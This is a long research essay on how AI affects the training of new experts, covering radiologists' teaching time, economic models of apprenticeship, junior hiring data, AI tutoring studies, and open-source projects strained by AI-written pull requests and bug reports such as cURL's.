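In Applied Radiology's *Academic Radiologists Look for Help from AI to Meet Demands* (2025), Gelareh Sadigh, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, says that when a scan shows something abnormal, she likes to spend 15 to 20 minutes discussing it with her trainee, including other conditions that can look the same. When her list of unread scans is long, she doesn't have time to do this. The researchers in Wisconsin saw almost no dedicated teaching apart from the short sessions in which a senior goes over a trainee's cases. They thought constant disruption might be making doctors cut teaching to keep up with the scans.

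RVUs can't be the whole explanation, because teaching time is also under pressure in Britain, where most radiologists are on NHS salaries. The Royal College of Radiologists found that since 2015 the typical consultant's weekly allowance for teaching, research and other supporting work has dropped from eight hours to six. One radiologist told the college, "I've stopped being a trainer due to lack of time." The main cause seems to be a staff shortage. Over the past five years the number of complex scans has grown by 5.9% a year, while the number of radiologists has grown by 3.9%.

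Contact with other doctors has increased. Over the same decade, the time British consultants spent on multidisciplinary meetings, where specialists discuss patients' cases together, rose from about 4 hours a week to 6.4. These meetings have fixed slots in the timetable and, unlike teaching, benefit patients being treated now.

### What AI has done so far

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress. Nine years later Britain had about 11 applicants for each training post in the specialty and was short of more than 2,300 consultants. Three-quarters of its radiology departments were using AI. In the census, the heads of those departments reported how each kind of tool had affected their workload. The last three columns of the table below cover only departments that used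 that kind of tool.

| Use of AI | Departments using it | Less work | No change | More work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images | 58% | 13% | 73% | 15% |
| Acquiring images | 41% | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Putting urgent scans first | 26% | 23% | 70% | 8% |
| Scheduling staff | 13% | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| Managing referrals and appointments | 12% | 6% | 83% | 11% |
| Drafting reports | 11% | 24% | 76% | 0% |

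Most departments, then, had no saved time to spend. Tools that help acquire images increased work the most, possibly because a faster scanner produces more scans for somebody to report. Tools that help interpret images can also add work. One radiologist told the Royal College of Radiologists that AI slowed down their stroke reporting, because checking it often meant concluding that it was wrong and explaining why in the report. In *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, which accompanied the census in June 2026, the college concluded that AI was not yet reducing radiologists' workloads overall.

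These are department heads' impressions, not measured times, and they cover a 12-month period ending around late 2025. Some departments had only just installed their tools, and the tools have improved since. The most encouraging row is also based on very few cases. The census's figures for England suggest that it covered roughly 160 departments, so perhaps 18 were drafting reports with AI and about four of them had less work as a result.

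Some American radiologists report the same experience. Andrew Moriarity, who runs a practice in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, told the student publication Issue Number One in 2026, "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI."

At one large American health system, saved time seems at first to have gone into more output. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists reading 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. Between 2019 and 2022, the health system introduced an AI tool at eight sites that flags scans that seem to show a clot and moves them to the top of the queue. Afterwards, the average radiologist read 10.4 of these scans a month, up from 5.3. Patients' death rates hardly changed, and the time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours.

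The doubling is a smaller change than it seems. The total number of scans rose by only 16%, so if both figures compare the same periods, about 40% fewer radiologists were reading these scans in a typical month. The hospitals may just have assigned the work to fewer people. Ten scans a month is also a small part of a radiologist's job, and the 3.6 hours include waiting as well as reading. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues present these results as descriptive and leave the tool's causal effect to later work, and they didn't measure teaching or consultation.

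### Could drafting tools give radiologists time to consult?

Sadigh expects AI to free up pockets of time during the day, which she hopes to spend teaching residents, talking to referring doctors and attending multidisciplinary meetings. Having AI draft reports is the most promising way to save time, because typing or dictating them takes up a good part of each case.

Langlotz's task-by-task estimate of the possible savings is the most detailed. He projects that AI could cut the hours radiologists need for the present volume of work by 33% within five years, with a range from 14% to 49%. Drafting is one of the two largest contributors. He assumes that it makes reading 20% more efficient, while the published evidence shows a 15% gain for ordinary X-rays. For many other tasks he had no reliable measurements, so he used his own judgement.

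But his model treats conversation with colleagues as something else AI can reduce, and assumes that automatic alerts will cut the time radiologists spend communicating with referring clinicians by 30%. Langlotz also expects growth in scanning to absorb the time saved. That could happen quickly in Britain. In the latest year, complex scans in England increased by 9% while the number of British consultant radiologists increased by 4.3%. At those rates, the number of complex scans per consultant would rise by a quarter in five years, enough to use up a 20% saving in reading time.

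Senior radiologists in teaching hospitals have long worked from drafts written by their trainees. Mohan, Salehi Sadaghiani and colleagues (2018), in *It is About 'Time'*, timed the reading of 358 brain scans. Seniors spent 4.20 minutes producing the report when they worked alone and 2.24 minutes when they had a trainee's draft, but their total time per scan was not significantly different. Some of the saved time may well have gone to teaching, since the trainee who wrote the draft was there. Software also gives seniors a draft to start from, but without a trainee to teach, they may spend the saved time on the next scan.

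### Bringing radiologists back to the clinic

Clinicians no longer had to come to the radiology department, so Baker proposed reducing radiologists' isolation by having them work beside the emergency room or the clinic, or even near the doctors' dining room. Several hospitals have since opened such *embedded reading rooms*.

In the best-documented comparison, by the researchers Tillack and Borgstede, Tillack spent ten days observing each of four reading rooms at a large academic hospital (AuntMinnie, *Key to clinician interaction?*). Two were embedded in clinical areas, for breast and musculoskeletal imaging, and two were in a basement. The embedded rooms had 100 contacts with referring doctors and the others had 75, and personal visits made up a larger share of contacts in the embedded rooms (Fierce Healthcare, *Reading rooms in clinical areas increase face-to-face time with referring docs*).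 But the rooms served different specialties, and Tillack and Borgstede warned that some specialties may be keener on meeting in person (Health Imaging, *Embedded reading rooms mean more face time with clinicians*). The numbers are also modest, with about 61 contacts of any kind in the musculoskeletal room during the ten days, when it handled 729 studies.

NYU Langone Medical Center in New York put a reading room within ten feet of the space where its urologists worked between patients. Diagnostic Imaging's *Integrated reading room helps radiologists clinicians work together* reports an average of 1.8 consultations per shift. About half concerned outside scans that patients brought in on discs, and only 5% involved a radiologist going over images with a patient. Ridley's *Integrated reading rooms enhance value of radiology* reports that clinic staff thought the room reduced unnecessary repeat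 scans, though this was their impression rather than a count. Diagnostic Imaging's *How Radiologists Can Interact Effectively With Referring Physicians* notes that NYU staffed its embedded rooms for half the day without hiring anyone.

The American College of Radiology took up the same cause nationally in 2013 with its Imaging 3.0 campaign, which urged radiologists to judge themselves by their value to patients and colleagues rather than by the number of scans they read. The campaign relied largely on examples from individual departments. Such examples can show that a change is feasible, but not whether radiologists nationwide now consult more.

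Some contact has returned in electronic form, as Reiner and colleagues predicted in 1999. Diagnostic Imaging's *Electronic consultations can beneficially change patient care* describes an online service that lets family doctors ask radiologists questions. These doctors would probably never have gone to a hospital film room, and in most cases the radiologist's answer changed their plan for the patient.

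Other departments have tried to keep conversations from interrupting radiologists while they read scans. The Wisconsin department created a separate "consult" role to handle calls and visitors. AuntMinnie's *Rad assistants can save practices hundreds of noninterpretive task hours* reports that one assistant at an Australian practice with more than 60 radiologists took over nearly 680 hours of non-reading work in a year. That is about 11 hours per radiologist, which can go to teaching only if the practice doesn't fill the time with more scans.

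Recht, a department chair, chose to lower the productivity target instead. In RSNA's *Managing Change is Central to Evolving Role of Radiology Leaders*, he complains that RVU benchmarks rise every year and describes a plan to return his department to its 2015–2016 productivity level, so that radiologists have time to teach, do research and talk to referring doctors. He concedes that the economics are challenging. His department would give up income from scans to pay for work that brings in none, at a time when there are more scans than radiologists can read.

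## Who trains the next experts when AI does the junior work?

Trainee radiologists who draft reports for a senior are, in effect, exchanging routine work for instruction. Other professions train their successors through a similar exchange. If software does the routine work, trainees have less to offer in return for instruction.

### The training bargain

The economist Gary Becker identified the problem that this exchange solves. A firm that spends money teaching someone a general skill, such as negotiating contracts, may lose that money when a rival hires her, so firms are reluctant to pay for such training. The trainee might be willing to pay for it herself, but she usually has no savings, and a bank can't repossess what she has learned if she defaults, so she offers her work instead.

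*The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, describes a law firm that bills a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. An associate who billed 2,000 hours a year would bring in $800,000 to $1.2 million, which covers her salary and leaves some money for the partners who correct her work. The contract review that teaches her the job therefore also pays for her training.

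AI that reviews contracts in minutes threatens both. In Becker's account, firms hesitated to train people because rivals might poach them. Garicano's "AI-Becker problem" is that firms may now hesitate even without rivals, because clients will no longer buy what a beginner produces.

Law firms, banks and consultancies have relied heavily on this bargain, but some professional training does not depend on it. Volunteers mentor newcomers in Google Summer of Code, an open-source programme, and universities and research grants support doctoral students in mathematics.

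### When is a junior still worth training?

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models when firms will still train juniors in exchange for their work. In the model, a junior can't pay for training in advance and can't credibly promise to pay afterwards. A firm that taught her everything at the start would then lose her, so it spreads the teaching out and benefits from her work while she learns.

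Luis Rayo explains in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species* (2026) how AI changes the bargain between firms and juniors. A junior is useful only once she can do something AI can't do on its own, so the firm has less to gain from training her. But AI may also let a well-trained lawyer do more valuable work than before, which would give the firm more reason to train her.

The outcome depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the *expertise leverage ratio*. In the latest version of their paper, this is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. In an earlier version, from 2025, it was the value of a graduate working with AI divided by what AI produces alone. The two definitions give similar ratios if a novice who barely beats AI produces about as much as AI does, but they differ if AI makes that novice more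 productive too. In both versions, a ratio above Euler's number, e (about 2.72), guarantees that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI.

A simplified version of the model, close to one Garicano and Rayo published in 2017, shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces $300,000 of work a year, and both she and the firm discount the future at 10% a year. During training she works without pay, but she can leave at any time and earn the full value of the work she can already do. With five years of training left, earning $300,000 a year from the end of training is worth as much to her as earning about $182,000 a year from today. If the firm has already taught her enough to earn more than that, she leaves. If it has taught her less, it gets less work out of her than it could. So the firm teaches her at a pace that makes her output grow by 10% a year until it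 reaches $300,000.

The firm also has to choose how long training should last. Her output grows at the same rate at which the firm discounts the future, so every year of it is worth the same to the firm on the day she starts. The total gain is her starting output multiplied by the number of years:

gain = T · Y · e^(−rT)

Here Y is the graduate's yearly output, r is the discount rate and T is the length of training in years. One more year of training gives the firm another year of work, but her starting output has to be about 10% lower. At ten years the two effects cancel, because the extra year adds a tenth to the total and the lower start takes a tenth away. Over that time her output grows by a factor of e, from about $110,000 to $300,000. With a discount rate of 20%, training would last five years, but her output would still grow by a factor of e.

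AI interferes with her training only if it can do the work she would have started with. If the ratio is above e, the firm would have started her above AI's level anyway. Below e, she has to start at a higher level than she otherwise would, which leaves less to teach her and shortens the training. The table gives invented cases, all with a 10% discount rate.

| Case | Graduate's yearly output | Output needed to beat AI | Ratio | Years of training | Firm's total gain |
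|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $300,000 | none | none | 10 | $1.10 million |
| Low floor, higher ceiling | $400,000 | $80,000 | 5 | 10 | $1.47 million |
| High floor, same ceiling | $300,000 | $200,000 | 1.5 | 4.1 | $0.81 million |
| Floor close to the ceiling | $300,000 | $280,000 | 1.07 | 0.7 | $0.19 million |

In the last case, recruiting and supervising a junior could easily cost more than the firm would gain, and the firm would stop hiring juniors. But a ratio below e doesn't have to end training. If the floor were $200,000 and AI also raised a graduate's output to $400,000, the ratio would be only 2 and training would last about seven years, but the firm would gain $1.39 million, more than it did before AI.

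In the simplified version, the firm can bring a recruit up to her starting level instantly and for free, which is optimistic. A real graduate might need years of teaching before she could outperform AI, and someone would have to support her in the meantime. Rayo thinks universities could do more of this early teaching, especially of general principles that help people direct AI and judge its output. He also mentions public grants and loans, or contracts that keep trainees on lower pay for longer, but warns that both options are costly.

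### Why firms may automate too much junior work

Garicano and Rayo ask whether training is profitable for the firm. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, asks how everyone else is affected when firms decide it isn't. The model described here comes from his heavily revised June 2026 version.

People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each expert runs a project with N routine tasks. Machines do I of them, and the expert hires a novice for each of the rest, so she trains N − I people. Those novices pick up her tacit knowledge by working beside her and end up exactly as skilled as she is. Because each active expert trains more than one successor, good methods spread and the weakest experts drop out. In the long run, output grows in each period by a factor of:

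(N − I)^θ

The exponent θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. If they are barely better than everyone else, copying them achieves little.

Ide illustrates the model with N = 2.7, I = 1 and θ = 0.5. Each expert then trains 1.7 novices on average, and output grows by 30% per period. If machines take over another 0.5 tasks, each expert trains only 1.2 novices, and growth falls to about 10%. Output first rises by 68%, partly because machines in this example are twice as productive as novices. But by the third period after the change, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the extra automation, and the gap keeps widening. The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern of an early gain and a later loss holds generally in the basic model.

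In this example, the best experts take on fewer novices, and the novices they would have taken on work for less skilled experts and learn less. Nobody loses a job, so a government that counted only junior jobs would see no problem.

Replacing juniors with machines could be a sensible choice for each expert but a mistake for society. Suppose a star partner has a junior who works for free and produces $100,000 of value a year. A machine doing the same tasks would produce $130,000 after its own cost, so the partner would gain $30,000 by switching. If the junior's next-best mentor is much worse, he might lose $200,000 in future earnings. He would pay the partner $50,000 to keep his place, but he has no money, can't borrow against what he hopes to learn, and can't take a pay cut because his wage is already zero, so the partner chooses the machine.

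If this explanation is right, many more people should want to work for top experts than there are places. Ide points out that McKinsey accepts only 0.6% of applicants and Boston Consulting Group 1%, though he admits that firms also turn people down for lack of ability.

The harm depends on what AI automates. Ide finds no harm from automating tasks that never brought novices into useful contact with experts, which may include some filing and formatting. New kinds of work for juniors speed up growth, and tools that make juniors more productive don't slow it. Even automating junior work can help if it saves so much supervision time that top experts take on more projects and hire more juniors overall. That is less likely when the machine is only slightly better than a novice, or when the remaining human tasks take up most of the expert's attention. Because the gains come before the losses, whether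 society loses overall depends on how much weight it gives to later generations.

The size of the loss is very uncertain. In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, Ide estimated that automating 5% of entry-level tasks would lower annual growth in American output per person by 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would lower it by 0.35 points. In the second case, output at the end of the century would be about 14% lower than without AI. He called these back-of-the-envelope calculations rather than a forecast, and they ignored any help AI might give to innovation. The main text of the revised version drops the estimate, so I would put little weight on the figures.

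### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

The best evidence on junior jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

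The gap opened because firms hired fewer beginners; they mostly didn't dismiss young workers. The rate at which people left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. The training models would predict this, since a firm that has already paid to train someone has less reason to let her go.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Youth employment fell in the occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, with no similar decline where they mostly worked with AI.

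But other things besides AI changed after 2022. Interest rates had risen, remote work had spread, and the pandemic had disrupted education. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for some of these differences.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
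| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, while adjusting for education halves it. With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The interpretation depends on why education matters. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, the adjustment rightly removes something that AI didn't cause. If AI replaces graduates because it is good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

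The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI, because exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic and were already losing that advantage before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the gap has moved by about 30 percentage points since mid-2020, and that 13 of those points only reversed the boom. The other 17 are harder to explain this way, because the decline continued for more than three years after exposed jobs had returned to their earlier position.

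The ADP payroll sample also over-represents large firms. The gap for 2022 to 2024 was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2, and possibly zero, in the national American Community Survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the decline. I think AI probably explains some of it, but we can't tell how much from these data.

Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum used résumés and job postings to compare firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that hadn't. Ide reports that junior employment at the adopting firms fell by 9% relative to the others, while senior employment was unaffected. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, adds that slower hiring was the main cause and that promotions of existing staff rose. Faster promotion would fit a shorter training period, as in Garicano and Rayo's model. However, firms that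 adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

Some studies find no decline. Ide cites an American one in which younger workers gained jobs and pay as AI spread, and a Danish one in which chatbots changed people's tasks but hardly affected their earnings.

The evidence about law is thinner, even though lawyers are the standard example in these theories. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list lawyers among the remote-friendly jobs with relatively low AI exposure, so the fall in exposed occupations is little evidence about junior associates. Much of the rest is anecdote or comes from interested parties. Garicano's essay quotes an innovation head at the law firm Allen & Overy, who said that firms not adopting AI would be at a serious competitive disadvantage. It also cites SignalFire, a venture capital firm, whose analysis of LinkedIn profiles found that hiring of new graduates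 had fallen 25%. Silicon Continent itself calls the hiring data available at the time the weakest type of evidence, because it shows only that two trends moved together.

None of these studies shows what happened to training. A firm might hire fewer juniors and teach them better, or hire the same number and leave them to work unsupervised with a chatbot. Ide also notes that nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors go, which is the subject of his theory. The press has reported graduates moving to smaller and less prestigious firms, but there is no systematic data.

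### Can AI do the teaching?

If AI automates the work beginners learn from, perhaps it can also teach them. A beginner with a patient AI tutor available all day might learn more than an associate who spends two years reviewing contracts, since much of that work was never very educational. AI can also help beginners do better work immediately. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes a study of about 5,000 customer service agents in which AI assistance raised the productivity of novice and low-skilled workers by 34%.

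The essay argues that such workers are retrieving expertise rather than acquiring it. The headline figure can't show whether this is true, because it measures what people produce while they have the tool. A researcher has to test them without it to find out what they have learned.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised experiment from Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, and afterwards everyone took a quiz without it. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest difference on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance.

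People need to find errors when AI writes the code, so the result is worrying for quality assurance as well as for training. But people in the AI group who asked the assistant to explain ideas, or who made sure they understood the code it gave them, typically scored 65% or more, while those who let it do most of the work scored below 40%. People chose how to use the assistant, so the higher scorers may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups were also tiny, and a quiz taken minutes after a task can't show what somebody will know after a year on the job.

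The Slow Panic's blog post *The Apprenticeship Cliff* describes a more hopeful result from an experiment with tutors. Researchers randomly gave some human tutors Tutor CoPilot, an AI system that suggested what to do during a lesson, such as asking a guiding question. Students of the assisted tutors were more likely to master the topic, and the gains were largest among tutors who had previously been rated lower. The assisted tutors were also less likely to give the answer away. The AI improved the teaching, but students still had to do the thinking themselves, whereas people using Shen and Tamkin's assistant could leave it to the AI.

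Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* calls the necessary effort "productive struggle": people develop lasting understanding by explaining things, correcting errors and reasoning when they aren't sure of the answer. That would explain both experiments and suggests that a firm could get very different results from the same software. A law firm might have an associate mark up a contract herself before she sees the AI's version, then explain to a partner why the two differ. This would take longer than letting the AI review the contract, so a firm that rewards associates for finished contracts will be tempted to skip it.

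Juniors may also choose to learn less. In the first version of his paper, Ide considered AI advisers that give experts access to knowledge they failed to acquire when they were young. Such advisers make up for some of the lost training, but they also give novices less reason to put effort into learning, since help will be available later.

Practice could also move out of the workplace. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a shift from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice", in which people build expertise in simulations instead of on real cases. A trainee negotiator could go through a hundred difficult deals in a month without losing a client. But she or somebody else has to pay her living costs while she practises, a problem that paid junior work used to solve.

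In the *Journal of Expertise*, Rousse and Scapini propose a compromise they call AI-calibrated apprenticeship, in which novices would learn partly with AI but under the guidance of human mentors. They describe the idea as exploratory. It would save mentors less time than an AI tutor alone would.

### What a junior job provides besides skill

Judgement is the hardest part of expertise to teach without a job. Ide gives the example of investment banking, where filling in a financial model is largely standard work, but choosing the right model and noticing when the numbers are wrong take judgement. Juniors pick this up partly by watching what a senior worries about. Ide cites research at a large company in which younger engineers received more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. Other employers also became more likely to hire them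 away, which Becker thought would discourage firms from training people.

AI may eventually teach some of this judgement as well. It has been trained on far more contracts than any partner has read, and it can give a trainee one case after another to decide. It is much less able to sponsor her. A partner who has watched an associate handle a difficult call can take her to the next client meeting, recommend her for promotion and defend her when she makes a mistake. Those favours depend on the partner's standing with others and his willingness to risk some of it.

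Ide describes a study of new economists who entered the academic job market in weak years. They started at lower-ranked institutions than they otherwise would have, and their research output suffered for years. Ide treats this as a sign that people learn more at better institutions, though better contacts and a more impressive CV could also have contributed to the difference.

Finally, professions control who may join them. A medical graduate can't replace her residency with an AI course, because she needs supervised experience with patients before she can practise independently. Even if AI taught every aspiring doctor or engineer the necessary skills for free, the number of new experts would still depend on how many beginners hospitals and firms were willing to take on.

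## What have AI-written contributions done to open-source communities?

Unlike hospitals and law firms, open-source software projects mostly haven't had to choose how many beginners to take on, because anyone can read their code, change it and offer the change back. Much of the work is done by volunteers, including many of the *maintainers*, who review, accept and look after contributions. Projects have traditionally found new maintainers among the strangers who send them code.

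### How a newcomer becomes a maintainer

A newcomer often starts with a task that maintainers have labelled a "good first issue", such as fixing a confusing error message. She makes the change in her own copy of the code and submits a *pull request*, which asks the maintainers to include it. A maintainer might reply that the same message appears in two other places and that she should add a test. By responding, she learns how the project works, and the maintainer learns how she takes criticism. After many exchanges like this, the maintainers may trust her enough to let her review other people's changes.

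Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, describe reviewing a newcomer's first contribution as an investment that may produce a long-term contributor. If only the code counted, the review would often be a waste of time, since the maintainer could have made the fix faster himself. The Zig programming language project makes the same argument in an essay on what it calls "Contributor Poker".

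In an invented example, a maintainer spends three hours reviewing each newcomer's change, which he could make himself in one. Each newcomer therefore takes two extra hours of his time. If one in 20 stays, he spends 40 extra hours to gain a lasting colleague, which is worthwhile. If AI then brings in ten times as many submissions but no more committed people, only one in 200 stays, and gaining that colleague takes 400 extra hours. If his own AI tool can make each change in a few minutes, the total rises to nearly 600.

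He could avoid this if he could tell which newcomers were serious. A plausible change used to take hours of studying the project, so most people who weren't interested gave up before submitting one. Now AI can write the change, the explanation and the replies to the reviewer's questions. Beginners' mistakes have also become less informative. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a mentor who could once see from a patch what had confused its author, but "now these gaps are smeared by LLM".

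### What happened in Google Summer of Code

Google Summer of Code pays newcomers a stipend to work on open-source projects under a mentor. More than 1,000 organisations have taken part since 2005, and some former participants return as mentors. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) read messages sent to the mentors' private mailing list between ChatGPT's release and March 2026. They found 15 threads with 194 replies about AI and mentoring, all from March 2025 or later. They then interviewed 15 mentors and administrators, chosen from 132 respondents to cover a range of experience and attitudes to AI.

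The problems began when mentors selected applicants, whom they judge partly by a written proposal and some small starter tasks. One mentor received proposals that still contained the chatbot's introduction, "here is the proposal you asked for". Another chose an applicant with a sound proposal, then found that the person couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. One organisation had set starter tasks of varying difficulty to tell applicants apart. AI made the tasks less useful for this, so the organisation had to meet more applicants in person, which took longer.

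Mentors who couldn't trust the selection had more to check later. One mentor asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer. One contributor couldn't submit more work until their AI usage limit renewed. Some contributors sent 5,000-line pull requests and expected a full review within two days. Mentors could no longer assume that anyone had read the code before sending it, and they had to enforce their organisation's AI rules. Several described this as policing rather than mentoring.

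The extra checking took time from teaching and made mentors less keen to return. One organisation left the programme because it couldn't handle the work. When a mentor leaves, the programme also loses the future mentors that person would have trained, so a problem with one year's applications can cause a shortage of mentors several years later.

Mentors looked for evidence that was harder to fake. Some favoured applicants with months of earlier contributions, or watched applicants write code over a shared screen. One proposed starter tasks that depend on knowing the project. One organisation let applicants who had broken its AI rules rewrite their proposals, and accepted some who did.

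This is good evidence of how the harm can spread, but not of how common it is. A mailing list attracts people with complaints, and the researchers interviewed no newcomers, so we have only the mentors' impressions of what newcomers learned. Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which programmers who used AI did worse on a later quiz, gives those impressions some independent support.

### Did strangers' pull requests get worse?

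Afroz and colleagues looked for the same problem in the records of 294 popular projects, which received about 1.2 million pull requests from 2023 to 2025. They compared 2025 with a projection based on 2023 and 2024, the same approach that Doran and colleagues took in their study of family doctors. One-time contributors are people who submitted only one pull request or issue (a bug report or request) to a project.

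| Contributors | Extra pull requests per week, all projects | Change in number | Change in share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 520 | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| Recurring | 497 | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| One-time | 25 | +5.8% | −18.2% |

The acceptance rate for one-time contributors' pull requests was 18.2% lower than expected. That is a difference of about nine percentage points, which implies that projects accepted roughly 41% of these pull requests instead of 50%. The pull requests may have been worse, or maintainers may have become quicker to reject people they didn't know. Either way, a serious newcomer's first attempt was less likely to succeed.

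But one-time contributors sent only 25 of the extra pull requests each week, fewer than one for every ten projects. Nearly all the growth in these projects came from people who contributed more than once, although many maintainers' complaints are about strangers.

The estimates have other weaknesses. The overall acceptance rate fell by less than the rate for either group, which is hard to explain because the mix of the two groups barely changed. Afroz and colleagues estimated each row separately, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their exact size. They had no comparison group without AI, and other things changed in 2025. The number of issues fell by 8%, although they had expected a rise, and a check showed that the figures for issues had begun to shift before 2025.

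### The cURL bug bounty

cURL is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. From April 2019 it paid people who found security flaws, an arrangement called a *bug bounty*. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures that show what happened to the reports.

| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as security flaws |
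|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2024 | about 6 a month | 15% |
| 2025 | 3 to 4 a week in September | under 5% |
| 2026 | more than 1 a day in May, about 10 a day in late October | above 11% on average |

The first row comes from *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), in which Stenberg counted 73 confirmed flaws in 477 reports. False reports also took a lot of time. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg wrote that assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved several members of a seven-person team. Some AI-written reports described crashes that had never happened, in functions that didn't exist.

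cURL ended the bounty in January 2026, after paying over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Stenberg blamed AI, but also people who exaggerated their findings and rarely helped to fix anything. Money was probably part of the attraction. It can't be the whole explanation, because other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had seen no comparable rise.

The number of reports fell at first, then rose again. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk had been replaced by more reports of higher quality. Ending the payments may have driven away people who sent nonsense, but AI tools were improving in the same months, so it's hard to say how much the change in payments mattered.

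The better reports take longer to assess and rarely include a fix, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). In May, he wrote in *The pressure* that he spent almost all his days on security reports, that this work took priority over everything else in the project, and that his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his hours. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he argued that people who suggest ignoring AI-written reports misunderstand the problem, because most of the reports are now accurate and users would be less safe if he ignored them.

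In October the curl team began asking people to report minor flaws in public instead of privately, as Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Over 90% of submissions in recent years had been below the "high" severity level. Outsiders can now help assess these reports, and in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) Stenberg invites them to challenge the team's decisions. This response to overload is unusual because it opens more of the work to newcomers.

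cURL also asked for AI's help. In November a scanning service from Anthropic sent it 45 claimed security flaws, many with suggested fixes, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was backwards: the proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Most of the findings were useful, but somebody who knew the code had to find the one that was dangerous.

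### What rules have projects adopted?

Many projects have written policies on AI contributions, almost all recently. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and added those of 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code, usually with conditions, despite the publicity about bans.

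The table compares the main responses. The shares of policies and the 188 countermeasures come from Hora and colleagues, and the figure for beginner tasks comes from Robles and German's study of 209 projects. The last two columns are inferences from how the rules work, because none of these studies followed newcomers long enough to test those inferences.

| Response | How common | Saves maintainers' time? | Protects the supply of newcomers? |
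|---|---|---|---|
| Require disclosure of AI use | 48.8% of policies | Little | Little |
| Require close human involvement, such as understanding and testing the change | 67.3% of policies | Partly | Probably |
| Ban AI-written code | 14.9% of policies | Partly | Partly |
| Close poor pull requests with little or no review | 91 of 188 countermeasures | Yes | No |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 of 188 countermeasures | Yes | No |
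| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 of 188 countermeasures | Yes | No |
| Protect beginner tasks as learning opportunities | 6 of 209 projects | Little | Yes |

Disclosing AI use can create more work for reviewers. One Summer of Code mentor ran extra tests whenever a contributor disclosed it, and estimated that this added 20–30% to his review time. Many contributors probably don't disclose their AI use. In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) looked at eight established scientific projects that all ask for disclosure. In the median project, only 4.56% of pull requests in 2026 included a disclosure.

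Bans are hard to enforce, since mentors found it nearly impossible to prove that AI had written something. Of the 42 projects with bans in Robles and German's sample, 34 cited the burden on maintainers and 14 cited contributors' learning. A ban could protect learning if people obeyed it, but it might also exclude someone who needs AI to write clear English. Some bans make exceptions for translation.

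Reviewers can ask contributors to explain their changes without having to determine who wrote the code. One mentor asks, "Why did you choose to do it this way", and treats a failure to answer as a warning. Answering shows some understanding, and a contributor who can't answer may still learn something from the conversation, so it can serve as both a check and mentoring. But a contributor can paste the question into a chatbot. Live conversations make that harder, though they take time that volunteers may not have.

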